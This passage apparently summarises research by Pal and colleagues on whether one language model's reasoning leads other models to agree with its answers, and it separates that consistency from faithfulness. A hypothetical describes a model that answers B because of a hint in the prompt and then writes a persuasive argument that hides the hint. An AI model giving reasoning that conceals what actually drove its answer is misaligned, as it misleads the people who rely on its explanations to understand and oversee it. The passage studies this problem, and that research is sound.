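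Shared reasoning raised agreement between models from 25 to 66 percent on 100 medical calculations. On tasks where models had to work out an instruction from examples, it raised the agreement score from 54 to 62 percent. Removing the stated answer from a medical calculation may remove little information, because if the text still gives the formula and the patient's values, the model only has to do the arithmetic.

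The models often agreed on a wrong answer. GPT-OSS-20B got 43 percent of the calculations right with its own reasoning but 24 percent when given a much smaller model's reasoning. Pal and colleagues also further trained a small DeepSeek model on medical calculations by rewarding correct answers. After this training, agreement among the models that read its reasoning rose from 11 to 39 percent, while their average accuracy went from 30 to 29 percent.

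Agreement between models also does not show that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a model answers B to an exam question only because the prompt contains "Hint: B", then writes a persuasive argument for B that never mentions the hint. Five other models read the argument and also answer B. All six models agree, but the explanation is unfaithful because the first model would have answered C without the hint. The explanation "I chose B because of the hint" would have been faithful, but the other models might have ignored it and answered C.

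Pal and colleagues treat consistency and faithfulness as separate properties and claim only consistency. Consistency may still matter to someone who wants to learn about the problem rather than the model. In a small survey that compared only four sources of explanations, 15 researchers tended to prefer the explanations that produced more agreement between models. Pal and colleagues warn that different models may share a bias towards a particular explanation, in which case their agreement would not show whether it helps a person.
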